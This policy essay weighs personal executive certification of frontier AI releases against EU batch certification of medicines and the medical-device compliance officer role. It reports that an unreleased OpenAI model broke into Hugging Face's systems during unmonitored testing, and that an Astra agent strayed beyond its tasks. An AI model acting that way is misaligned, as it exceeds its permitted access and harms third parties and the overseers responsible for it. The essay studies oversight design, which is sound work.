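# Requiring named executives to certify that an AI model is safe to release

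## What a personal certificate adds to a company's release decision

A personal certificate is a statement signed by a named individual, whom a court, regulator or employer can hold to account for it. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify its financial reports. In the European Union, a qualified professional certifies each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. Some lawmakers want similar certificates for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws often define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a senior officer of the developer to sign a statement of compliance, but the governor vetoed it.

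The effect of such a signature would depend on how developers now decide to release a model, meaning to give people outside the company access to it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on general release in September 2026, is a good test case. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by mid-August the company had paused work on Astra because the model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety rules. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In the same post, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit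 access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company planned to keep the strongest cyber tools for a limited group of testers and give everyone else the rest.

If a criminal gang bypassed those safeguards and used Astra to shut down a hospital's network, the hospital could sue OpenAI and a regulator could investigate the company. It is much less clear whether any person at OpenAI would have to answer for approving the release.

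### How developers approve a release today

The large developers work from safety frameworks, which are written rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and regulators in California, New York and the EU then built on them, as the research group GovAI noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

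Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lays out the usual sequence. Staff first run general benchmarks on a new model, covering abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, to look for early signs of dangerous capability. If they find such signs, testers try hard to draw out everything the model can do, and assessors rate it low, medium, high or critical for each kind of risk. If a rating is high or critical, staff must add safeguards and test again until it falls to medium or below. They then send the results to "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance "(or their delegates)", with a recommendation in which they argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy deployment. The officers or their delegates make the decision, and must also assess whether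 staff prepared the recommendation in a good-faith attempt to find the limits of the model's abilities and mitigate the risks. Microsoft publishes a summary of the evaluations and the risk rating.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. "The CEO or a person designated by them" makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members and may decide without the group's participation. The board can reverse the decision. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, saying that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

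Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decisions together. They approve a Risk Report that covers all the company's publicly available models and some that it only uses internally, and they decide on any release plans that follow from it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism of it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so Anthropic can release a new model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than those already analysed,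 the company publishes a separate analysis of it. A law that required a certificate for each release would therefore need a step that Anthropic's main approval cycle lacks, although the Responsible Scaling Officer does approve individual deployments.

None of the three frameworks names a person. Naming an office is nearly as good when only one person can hold it, since anyone can look up who was chief executive on a given day. But where the frameworks refer to designated persons or delegates, an outsider cannot tell who made a particular decision. The frameworks also set no penalty for an executive who approves a release carelessly. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if an investigation confirms a breach of the framework, which could mean dismissal or just a change to a checklist.

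The wider field looks weaker on this point. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and often could not tell who held the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft 25%. The scores rate only the documents, and a company may have clear lines of authority it has never written down. Microsoft and Anthropic have also revised their frameworks since. But an outsider trying to work out whom to question after an accident has only the documents to consult.

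### Company liability and individual liability

A company is a legal person, so it can be fined for breaking a legal duty. The executives who made the decision usually pay nothing unless they committed a wrong themselves or a statute makes them liable because of their role. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though according to Stelling and colleagues, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

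At OpenAI, an individual decides whether to deploy a model, but the legal duty to comply falls on two companies. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a second framework published in May 2026 to explain how OpenAI meets the new laws, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The *Preparedness Framework*, which details how the company decides on deployments, gives that decision to the chief executive or a designated person. Anthropic also has two documents, a compliance framework for SB 53 and a voluntary policy. It has argued that the law should forbid lying about whether a lab follows its framework, but the ban it proposes would apply to the lab rather than to an individual.

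Executives can be held personally liable in addition to the company. The argument for doing so is that a fine on the company falls mostly on its shareholders, while an executive who pushed a release through may already have collected a bonus or left the company.

Certifying a release also differs from approving it, though people often blur the two. Approval is a decision, which may be wise or reckless, while a certificate makes a claim about the model or the work behind it, and that claim can be false. This matters in practice because American courts are reluctant to second-guess a business decision that executives made in good faith and on reasonable information, but they are used to dealing with people who knowingly sign false statements. Executives can now approve a release without asserting anything in particular, and a certification rule would require them to make a written claim first.

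### The four parts of a certification regime

Every certification regime has a signer, a statement, evidence for the statement, and a consequence if the statement is false or the signer neglected the work. Developers already have rough versions of the first three.

The signer should have the power to stop the release and know enough to judge it, but the same person does not always have both. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads the detailed reports, but its members cannot block a launch, and the framework rules out any "filibuster". The chief executive has that power and sees a recommendation. If a law required the group's chair to sign, the signer would be better informed but someone else would make the decision. Requiring the chief executive to sign would make the decision-maker responsible, but that person would know less about the model. The law can reduce this weakness by requiring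 a proper briefing and allowing the chief executive to rely on signed statements from more junior staff.

The certified statement has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. OpenAI already writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. A certificate could reuse much of that text and add the name of one person who vouches for it.

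Evidence is the hardest part for AI. In the same document, OpenAI treats the result of a one-off attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. A signer who relies on the tests therefore knows only the least the model can do and has to estimate what more it can do. Other dangerous industries deal with such gaps through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to argue as rigorously as in aviation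 or nuclear power.

Current frameworks lack a personal consequence for signing a false statement. That consequence can be lost pay, a fine, a ban from similar jobs or prison. The size of the penalty matters less if the law punishes only people who knew their statement was false, because a busy chief executive can often truthfully say that nobody mentioned the problem.

### Three things a person can certify

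Certificates with the same signer and the same penalty can commit the signer to very different things. A person can certify that an object meets a specification, that a process was followed, or that a judgement is honestly held.

To certify an object, the signer needs a specification written beforehand and a test that shows whether the object meets it, as there are for a batch of tablets. Some claims about Astra come fairly close to meeting these conditions. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests drawn from real use and from hostile testing. Another laboratory with the same requests and scoring rules could check that claim, but not whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because nobody has fixed how much is sufficient. All twelve developers in the study by Stelling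 and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and Microsoft is still researching what level of risk to accept for two of the five dangers it tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

An AI model also keeps changing in ways that a tablet does not. Within weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) made two additions to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a launch. One gave results on updated alignment tests, and the other described "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A certificate signed on launch day would have described Astra before dots were added.

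Certifying that a process was followed is easier than certifying that a model is safe. The signer states that testers ran the planned evaluations, that the advisory group reviewed the results, and that monitoring was switched on. Records can prove or disprove each statement. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of this kind about once a year, and expressly limits it to whether the company followed its procedures, not how well things turned out. If the process was poor, a process certificate can be true even when the model is dangerous.

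A person who certifies a judgement says roughly, "I have read the reports and I believe the risk is acceptable." This is false only if the signer did not believe it or had not read the reports. Microsoft's good-faith check is of this kind, and so is OpenAI's "we believe", though there the company makes the statement. Careful lawyers tend to prefer this form because signers don't have to claim more than they know. It is also hard to disprove without an email in which the signer admits to doubts. For frontier models, it looks most workable to combine firm statements about process with an honest opinion about the model itself, including the reasons for that opinion.

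### The reason to inquire, and how it can fail

The main argument for personal certificates is that they give the person who can stop a release a reason to ask questions before allowing it. An executive who is personally accountable for a statement wants to know what evidence supports it, and subordinates who expect these questions are more likely to have answers ready.

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows the kind of question a company can fail to ask. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin reported that nobody was monitoring the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. After retrospective testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident,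 but it had not been using them in this test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI named the incident, alongside the early results on Astra, as a sign of growing risk. It then required new monitoring for training its more capable models, which takes roughly 20% extra computing.

A certificate that the model was too weak to be dangerous probably would not have helped, since the people concerned seem to have believed that it was. A certificate that monitoring was running might well have helped, because someone would have had to check. Leaving monitoring off immediately saves the company a fifth of its computing bill, and the company pays if things go wrong. Personal liability would give the one executive who can order the monitoring a personal reason to do so. However, the breach happened before any release, so a certificate due only at release would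 have come too late. To address this kind of accident, lawmakers would need to cover testing and internal use as well.

Companies also hold models back without any such law. At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, as Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. That decision weakens any claim that executives will stop a release only when they are personally at risk. It is weaker evidence about whether they will look for faults, because OpenAI had already found this one, and the case for certificates rests on faults that nobody has looked for.

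The main worry is that signing becomes a formality. Lawyers draft a form, each layer of staff signs for the layer above, and the chief executive signs last without having learned anything. The certificate then makes the release look more careful than it was, and after an accident the company can present it as proof of diligence.

The other worry is scapegoating. If the law lets a company choose its signer, the company may choose someone senior enough to satisfy the regulator but too junior to delay a launch. Microsoft's phrase "or their delegates" is harmless in an internal procedure, where it lets busy people share work, but in a statute with penalties it would let the executives who control the launch date pass the legal risk to a subordinate who doesn't control it.

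## Batch release of medicines by a Qualified Person in the EU

Under EU medicines law, a company cannot sell a batch of a medicine (the quantity made in one production run) until a Qualified Person (QP) has certified it. The QP is a scientist who usually works for the company and must have the education and experience the law prescribes. A law can keep a company from passing the signature to a powerless subordinate if, like this one, it sets out who may sign and forbids any sale without that person's certificate.

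The role of Qualified Person (QP) dates from 1975. The current rules are in Articles 48 to 52 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for human use (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2019). The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), adds detailed guidance for QPs. GMP is the set of standards that medicine factories must meet for their premises, staff, equipment and records.

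The EU has adopted a replacement for the directive. According to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), an announcement by EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines, the new law enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of it applies only from December 2028. Until then, QPs work under the 2001 rules.

### Who can be a Qualified Person

The directive requires a Qualified Person to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, among them analytical chemistry, microbiology and toxicology. A course of three and a half years is enough if the graduate also completes a year of training, at least six months of it in a public pharmacy, and passes a university-level examination.

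The candidate then needs at least two years' experience with licensed manufacturers, analysing medicines and testing their quality. A five-year degree can reduce this to one year, and a six-year degree to six months. Somebody with six months in a factory laboratory may know little about sterile injections. Annex 16 therefore expects QPs to have detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for, and to be able to prove that they have kept up their training. In the UK, which kept the QP system after leaving the EU, the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice 2025* (2025) gives QPs a professional duty to refuse to certify types of product they do not know well enough.

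National authorities have some discretion over who qualifies as a QP. Denmark's regulator can waive the requirement that a QP has studied all the basic subjects. A trade article, *Authority uses Margin of Interpretation regarding Qualification as QP*, suggested that other countries could do the same to prevent a shortage of QPs. In the UK, *Requirements as to qualified persons* (2019), a regulation from the country's time as a member state, allows a company to accept a QP whose professional body vouches for their eligibility. Three bodies make these assessments for the British regulators, as the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The RSC Register of Eligible Qualified Persons* (2022) explains.

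A company must have at least one QP to get a manufacturing authorisation, the licence to make medicines. It must then keep a QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal, and tell the authority immediately if it has to replace one unexpectedly. These rules prevent a company from stockpiling finished medicine and only then looking for someone willing to sign. They also give the QP time to learn how the factory works before the first certificate is due.

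A QP can be at the company's disposal without being a full-time employee. The MHRA Inspectorate's *Maintaining control remote working and QP certification* (2020), a post by the UK's medicines inspectors, noted that some companies use part-time or contract QPs, although the company's licence must name them. EU rules do not set how many hours a QP must spend at the factory, and national inspectorates disagree about it, according to the trade article *Home office is a remote release possible*. A QP who is rarely on site has to rely far more on the records than one who is there every day.

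### One batch from manufacture to sale

Suppose a company makes blood-pressure tablets in Spain, packs them in Ireland, and buys the active substance from a plant outside the EU. Before production starts, the company must audit the supplier of that substance or hire someone else to do it. It normally also needs written confirmation from the exporting country's authority that the plant meets standards equivalent to the EU's and that inspectors visit it regularly, sometimes unannounced.

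In Spain, staff record each manufacturing step and the checks they make. Annex 16 requires every EU manufacturing site to have its own QP. The Spanish QP signs a "confirmation" that the site did its part according to GMP and its written agreement with the Irish site. The document identifies the product, the stage of manufacture and the batch number. The bulk tablets can then go to Ireland, where staff pack them and add a unique code and a tamper-evident seal to each box. A laboratory tests the finished tablets against the specification in the marketing authorisation, the regulator's earlier permission to sell this medicine. The tests might cover the amount of active substance and how quickly it dissolves.

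In deciding whether to certify the batch, the Irish QP is responsible for 21 matters listed in Annex 16. The records must be complete and signed by the right people. The test results must meet the specification, and the starting materials must come from the sources that the marketing authorisation allows. The auditors must have completed their audits and made the reports available to the QP. If a test gave an odd result, the investigation must have gone far enough to support a decision. The QP must also consider evidence from outside the batch, such as complaints, recalls, and tests on stored samples that show whether the product lasts until its expiry date.

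The QP can delegate all 21 tasks to trained staff or outside contractors. The QP must personally ensure only three further things: that the company's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra duties under national law, and that the certification is entered in the register. These personal checks are mostly administrative, while the tasks that can be delegated concern the medicine itself. The division is easier to understand in a factory with thousands of records, where no one person could repeat every check, but it allows a QP to lawfully certify a batch without having examined any of the medicine.

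Once satisfied, the QP signs a certificate that names the medicine, its strength, the batch number and the destination countries. The QP also enters the certification in a register, which must remain available to inspectors for at least five years. If the company has to recall the batch, investigators can see who certified it and who confirmed the earlier stages.

Until the QP certifies the batch, it has to stay in quarantine, either in a separate, labelled area or through a block in the stock-control software. The QP can therefore stop a release, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do. A pharmaceutical executive who overruled the QP would be selling an uncertified batch, which the rules forbid.

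The requirements are stricter if the finished tablets come from outside the EU. A laboratory in a member state must identify all the ingredients, measure at least all the active substances, and run the other tests that the marketing authorisation requires. The QP can skip these tests only if the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country. Companies may collect the test samples abroad, but they must show scientifically that the samples match what arrives. They must also test, at random intervals, some samples taken after importation. If one of those tests gives an unexpected result, the company should tell the supervising authority.

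### What the Qualified Person certifies

In Annex 16's standard certificate, the QP certifies that all the manufacturing stages took place "in full compliance" with the EU's GMP requirements and, for batches sold within the EU, with the marketing authorisation of each destination country. The certificate does not include a qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge", even though the QP may have learned about most of those stages from other people.

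The QP, however, certifies only how the company made and checked one batch. The regulator decided earlier that the medicine should be on the market, when it weighed the evidence on benefits and harms and granted the marketing authorisation. The company that holds this authorisation is responsible for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime.

Suppose the blood-pressure tablets damage the liver of one patient in 50,000, and the clinical trials were too small to reveal it. Every batch certificate could still be true, because the factory made exactly the product that the regulator had authorised. A side effect that the package leaflet warns about would not cast doubt on the QP's work either. But if staff used the wrong powder in one batch and a QP certified it anyway, that certificate would be false, even if the company caught the mistake before anyone took a tablet.

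The QP thus certifies both the product (the tablets meet their specification) and the process (staff followed the authorised method). The QP does not have to judge whether the medicine's risks are acceptable, which is a large part of why one scientist can truthfully sign such firm wording several times a week. It is debatable whether a frontier model resembles a batch, but an executive certifying that a model is safe would have to make both the QP's decision and much of the regulator's decision about acceptable risk.

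### Reliance on others and unexpected deviations

Annex 16 accepts that a QP has to rely on the company's quality system, its procedures for making and checking medicines, but the QP should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". If an outside firm audits a supplier, someone must assess and approve the audit report in writing, and the QP should have access to the supporting documents. Where the audit could reveal something critical to product quality, the QP should know the result before certifying the batch. The report also has to describe the audited areas accurately and in detail, so a one-page letter stating that the supplier passed would not be enough.

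A QP can take responsibility for every stage or share it with the QPs who confirmed particular stages. If they share it, they must agree in writing who is responsible for what, including who assesses the effect of any deviation. In the tablet example, the Irish QP could rely on the Spanish QP's confirmation for the pressing stage, but would still have to make sure all the necessary steps had taken place.

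Each person who confirms an earlier stage in this chain of signatures takes responsibility for that stage and must meet the same qualification rules as the person who signs at the end. A chain of corporate managers may lack this advantage. However, the guidance sets no minimum number of records that the certifying QP must read. Two conscientious QPs could reasonably disagree about how much checking is enough, and after an accident an inspector might want more than either of them did.

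Some manufacturing mistakes do not ruin the medicine. For example, a mixer might run for 25 minutes instead of 20 because an operator was called away. Annex 16 allows a QP to certify a batch after an unexpected deviation from the authorised process or GMP, but only if the active substance, other ingredients, packaging and finished medicine still meet their registered specifications. A QP cannot use this exception to certify tablets that fail their dissolution test.

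Even when the test results are fine, the company must investigate the deviation thoroughly and correct its root cause. It must also assess the possible effect on quality, safety and efficacy, and conclude that it is negligible. As part of this assessment, the company should consider whether to add the batch to the long-term stability programme, in case the extra mixing makes the tablets deteriorate sooner. Biological medicines, such as vaccines, need more caution because small process changes can affect them unexpectedly. If the company wants to keep mixing for 25 minutes, it may have to apply for a change to the marketing authorisation.

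The certificate's standard text has no space for a deviation tolerated under this exception, so the QP still certifies full compliance for a batch whose process departed from the rules. The investigation file is therefore more accurate than the certificate, and a reader who saw only the certificate would not learn that anything had gone wrong.

### What changes with the new directive

The new law keeps the QP and the certificate for each batch. A compromise text of the directive that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February shows the main changes, although the adopted wording may differ in places. It would let QPs hold degrees in more fields, including biotechnology and chemical engineering. Practical experience would no longer centre on laboratory analysis. Candidates would also need to know about supply chains, quality systems and regulatory files, which fits the way QPs now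 work. The trade article *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* says the qualification rules "do not bring a real relief".

The compromise text also makes both the company and the QP responsible for ensuring that the QP's experience suits the products the QP will certify. Under the 2001 directive, a QP could meet the formal requirements with experience of tablets and then take a job certifying vaccines, and the only restriction on this was in the guidance.

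The biggest addition concerns decentralised manufacturing, in which a company carries out some production or testing steps at smaller sites linked to a central one. The smaller sites would not need their own manufacturing authorisation. Instead, the QP at the central site would be responsible for supervising them, and would have to tell the authorities without delay about any situation that affected the quality or safety of the medicine. A QP with twenty such sites could easily end up vouching for places he or she hardly knows, so the text requires the resources for QP services to match the number of sites and the work they do.

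### Sanctions

Articles 48 to 52 of the directive require member states to ensure that QPs do their duty, either through administrative measures or by making them subject to a professional code of conduct. The articles set no fine or prison term for a QP who certifies carelessly, so the consequences can differ from one country to another.

Temporary suspension is the only sanction the articles name. A member state may allow it as soon as administrative or disciplinary proceedings begin, before anyone has proved that the QP failed in their duties. This is a serious threat because a suspended QP cannot certify batches, which is most of the job, and a company with no other QP cannot release its products. The Council of the EU's compromise text would apply a suspension to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, so a contract QP suspended at one factory could not continue at another.

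In the UK, the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice 2018* stated that all QPs must be subject to a professional code, and the 2025 edition also tells them to arrange adequate professional indemnity insurance. This insurance can reduce a QP's financial loss from a claim, but it cannot restore a lost right to certify batches.

Articles 48 to 52 do not require authorities to publish their actions against QPs, so outsiders cannot tell how often QPs are suspended unless a country chooses to publish this information. The rules are therefore better evidence of a QP's duties than of what happens when a QP fails to meet them.

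### Independence when the employer pays the salary

A QP who refuses to certify a batch may cost the employer millions of euros, and the employer decides on the QP's salary and promotion. Under the law, the QP's responsibilities apply regardless of the relationship with the company, so an instruction from the boss does not make a false certificate acceptable. The company must also enable the QP to do the work, for example by providing the necessary facilities. If the QP is replaced unexpectedly, the company must report it to the authority, which can then ask why the QP left.

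These protections have limits. The directive's articles on manufacturing (40 to 52) do not regulate the QP's pay or specifically forbid the company to dismiss a QP for refusing to sign, though national employment law may help. A contract QP is even easier to replace, because the company can let the contract expire. The directive also allows an owner who holds the manufacturing authorisation and has the right qualifications to act as the company's QP, so the person who profits from a batch may also certify it.

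If one QP refuses to certify a batch, a company with several QPs could also ask a more accommodating one. Annex 16 limits the choice to QPs of the manufacturers or importers described in the marketing authorisation. But Article 51 requires the register to record only certified batches, not refusals, so an inspector who read only the register would not know that the first QP had refused.

QPs have some bargaining power. If they are as scarce as the Danish example suggests, a QP who resigns over a bad batch should be able to find another job, while the company may struggle to find another QP. The company also gains little from dismissing one if the next candidate sees the same evidence and fears the same suspension. But this still depends heavily on the QP's courage and the job market. EU medical device law, by contrast, expressly protects a manufacturer's compliance officer from disadvantage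 within the company for doing the job properly.

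## The person responsible for regulatory compliance in EU medical device law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, requires every manufacturer of medical devices to have an expert who oversees its compliance. Article 15 created this role, called the person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC). The PRRC has express protection against the employer, which a Qualified Person lacks, but has no power to stop a release. The Regulation took effect in May 2021 and covers products from sticking plasters to pacemakers, including medical software. A parallel regulation has a matching article for diagnostic tests on samples such as blood.

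Regulators wanted an identified individual in the role, as Jury and Pinsi noted in *Person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC)*, a white paper from the standards body BSI. Article 15 is short, and most of the detail on how to apply it comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (MDCG 2019-7, 2023). The group has representatives from all the member states, but its guidance is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

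### Who can hold the role

The person responsible can qualify with either a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science plus one year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices, or four years of such experience without a degree. For makers of custom-made devices, such as an artificial limb built for one patient, two years' experience in a relevant field of manufacturing is enough. These requirements are much easier to meet than the prescribed science degree required of the Qualified Person.

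The guidance raises the qualification requirements slightly. A candidate's experience should be recent, substantial and related to EU requirements, so a year spent filing documents or shadowing a colleague does not count. The company has to collect evidence that its candidate qualifies, and an authority may ask to see it, for example during an inspection.

The PRRC must be an employee, and each manufacturer within a corporate group needs its own. The company enters the person's name and contact details in Eudamed, the EU's device database, and should correct them within a week of any change. The law does not require the PRRC to be a senior manager, whereas some frontier AI laws and bills have developers designate senior personnel. BSI's *Responsible persons* explains that several people can share the role if the company sets out each person's responsibilities in writing and leaves no duty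 uncovered.

A company with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets may hire a contractor to fill the role, provided the contractor is "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. According to the guidance, the contractor must be able to do the work and react in good time, but need not be available around the clock. The exception covers a large part of the industry. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would reform the device rules, Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies. About 90% are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees.

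A manufacturer outside the EU works through an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that carries out certain legal tasks for it. The representative also needs a PRRC, on staff or under contract, to make sure it does those tasks. The same person cannot be the PRRC for both the manufacturer and the representative, even if the two companies belong to the same group. If the manufacturer is a small firm, the two PRRCs also cannot come from the same consultancy. The Medical Device Coordination Group says this is because the representative is supposed to add a second level of scrutiny, and one person checking their own work would undermine it.

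### The five duties

Suppose a German company with 200 employees makes an insulin pump and wants to release new software that calculates the dose. Article 15 makes its PRRC responsible for ensuring five things.

The PRRC's first responsibility is to ensure that the company appropriately checks its devices under its quality management system before releasing them. The PRRC does not have to test a pump. The guidance suggests auditing or sampling the company's records to see whether staff ran every planned test, used the current versions of the technical standards and updated the files for the new software. The PRRC may also have to judge the content of these records, because a test report may not show that the pump meets the rules.

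Second, the manufacturer must draw up its technical documentation and EU declaration of conformity and keep them up to date. The technical documentation describes the device and the evidence for its safety and performance. In the declaration, the manufacturer states that the device complies with the Regulation. A named person must sign the declaration on the manufacturer's behalf, but that person need not be the PRRC.

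The third duty concerns post-market surveillance, which means collecting and analysing data about devices in use. The PRRC can assess whether the system collects the right data. For instance, if the helpline sorted complaints about the pump by phone model, staff might never notice that the complaints all involved the same dosing error.

Fourth, the PRRC has to make sure that the company reports serious incidents (such as a patient's collapse after an overdose), corrective actions (such as a recall), and certain trends in less serious problems to the authorities.

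The fifth duty applies to devices still being tested in clinical studies, for which the law does require a signed statement about safety. The signer states that the device meets the general safety and performance requirements "apart from the aspects covered by the clinical investigation", and that the manufacturer has taken every precaution on those aspects to protect the people in the study. This wording separates what the manufacturer can already show from what the study is meant to test. But the PRRC only has to make sure the statement is issued. The signer is the "natural or legal person responsible for the manufacture", which can be the company itself.

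### Ensuring a check and certifying a device

Article 15 therefore does not require the PRRC to sign a statement that a device is safe. Under the guidance, the manufacturer remains responsible for demonstrating a device's conformity. The PRRC oversees the procedures that should lead to conformity.

Unlike the signer of a certificate, a PRRC can fail without making any statement, for example by never looking at the incident reports, even if every pump works perfectly. But a PRRC who audited the right records and followed up every gap may have done the job properly even if a pump later harms someone. The duty also continues for as long as the pumps are in use.

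It is less clear how much "ensuring" demands. On a strict reading, the PRRC has failed whenever the company sends an incident report late, whatever the reason. On a milder reading, the PRRC only has to supervise competently. The guidance states that it does not interpret the duties further. It does tell the manufacturer to give the PRRC all the necessary information and to involve the PRRC "in the processes it deems relevant", which leaves much of the choice to the company. The milder reading seems fairer, since the PRRC may have had no say in the process that failed.

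### If the PRRC objects to a release

Suppose the pump company plans to release its software on Monday. On the Thursday before, the PRRC finds that nobody has run one of the planned tests on older pumps, and asks the chief executive to wait.

If the chief executive releases the software anyway, the company breaks the law, because it has not finished the checks that its quality system requires. The PRRC's warning also makes it hard for the chief executive to claim ignorance later. But Article 15 does not require the PRRC's consent for the release, so an overruled PRRC cannot keep the software off the market. If staff run the missing test over the weekend and the software passes, the company can release it even if the PRRC still has doubts.

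The PRRC is in a weaker position if staff have run all the tests and the PRRC's objection is a matter of judgement. They might think the remaining risk of an overdose is too high for small children, while the company disagrees and declares that the pump conforms. Unless a check was missing or inadequate, it is hard to say which part of Article 15 the company would have broken.

The company could write a veto for its PRRC into its quality system. A release without the PRRC's signature would then breach the company's release procedure, which the first duty protects. However, managers who can write such a procedure can usually change it. They could also divide the role and give the release checks to a colleague who meets the qualification rules and is more willing to approve releases.

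For many devices, the PRRC has less power than a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices and quality systems. A manufacturer needs a notified body's certificate before it can sell a device in the EU, except for most of the lowest-risk devices. It may also have to tell the notified body about a change before making it. If the new dosing software needs the notified body's approval, the chief executive cannot overrule a refusal. The PRRC can help by making sure the file the notified body receives mentions the missing test.

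The guidance says that a PRRC who cannot meet the obligations of the role should inform the manufacturer. In this example, the PRRC would be informing the same people who have just ignored the warning. Article 15 does not require the PRRC to report the disagreement to an authority before the release. The PRRC must ensure that the company reports the incident once a patient has been seriously harmed, so the duty to involve the authorities may begin only after the harm that the objection was meant to prevent.

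### Protection from the employer

Under Article 15(5), the PRRC "shall suffer no disadvantage within the manufacturer's organisation" for properly fulfilling their duties. The guidance gives dismissal and other penalties as examples. BSI's *Have you identified your person responsible for regulatory compliance?* describes the protection as covering financial and professional disadvantage. The protection applies to contractors as well as employees.

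The chief executive in the example can therefore release the software against the PRRC's advice but cannot lawfully fire the PRRC for giving it. This protection should make it easier for the PRRC to object early and in writing. It also gives a company that wants to remove a difficult PRRC a reason to cite other grounds, such as a reorganisation. A PRRC who is an outside contractor is more exposed, as a contract QP is, because they would have to show why the client did not renew the contract.

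Article 15 does not specify whether a mistreated PRRC should get the job back or receive compensation, which leaves the remedy to national law. Because the text refers only to the manufacturer's organisation, it does not clearly protect a PRRC who works for an authorised representative.

### Personal liability under national law

Article 15 sets no fine, ban or prison term for a PRRC who neglects their duties. Under Article 113, member states set the penalties for breaking the Regulation, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and can decide whether to punish individuals as well as companies. A PRRC who ignored a serious incident could therefore face a personal fine in one country while only the company paid in another. General criminal law might also apply if the neglect contributed to an injury, and an employer might try to recover its losses from the PRRC under employment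 law.

The Regulation is more specific about companies. It requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability for defective devices. If a manufacturer outside the EU has not met its obligations, its authorised representative can be liable alongside it. Neither rule requires the PRRC to compensate patients.

### The proposed reform

The European Commission proposed changes to the role in December 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify the device rules. It wants to remove the list of required degrees and years of experience, which it considers overly prescriptive. Manufacturers would still need a PRRC with the "requisite expertise", but the law would no longer specify how to prove it. Small firms would still need a PRRC "at their disposal", but no longer "permanently and continuously". The proposal would also remove the list of qualifications for authorised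 representatives, but their PRRC would still have to be permanently available.

The PRRC's five duties and protection from disadvantage would stay essentially the same, and the PRRC would gain no veto. The company would have two weeks instead of one to update its registered details. Eudamed's public pages would leave out the PRRC's details, so patients could not look up who held the role, although the authorities still could.

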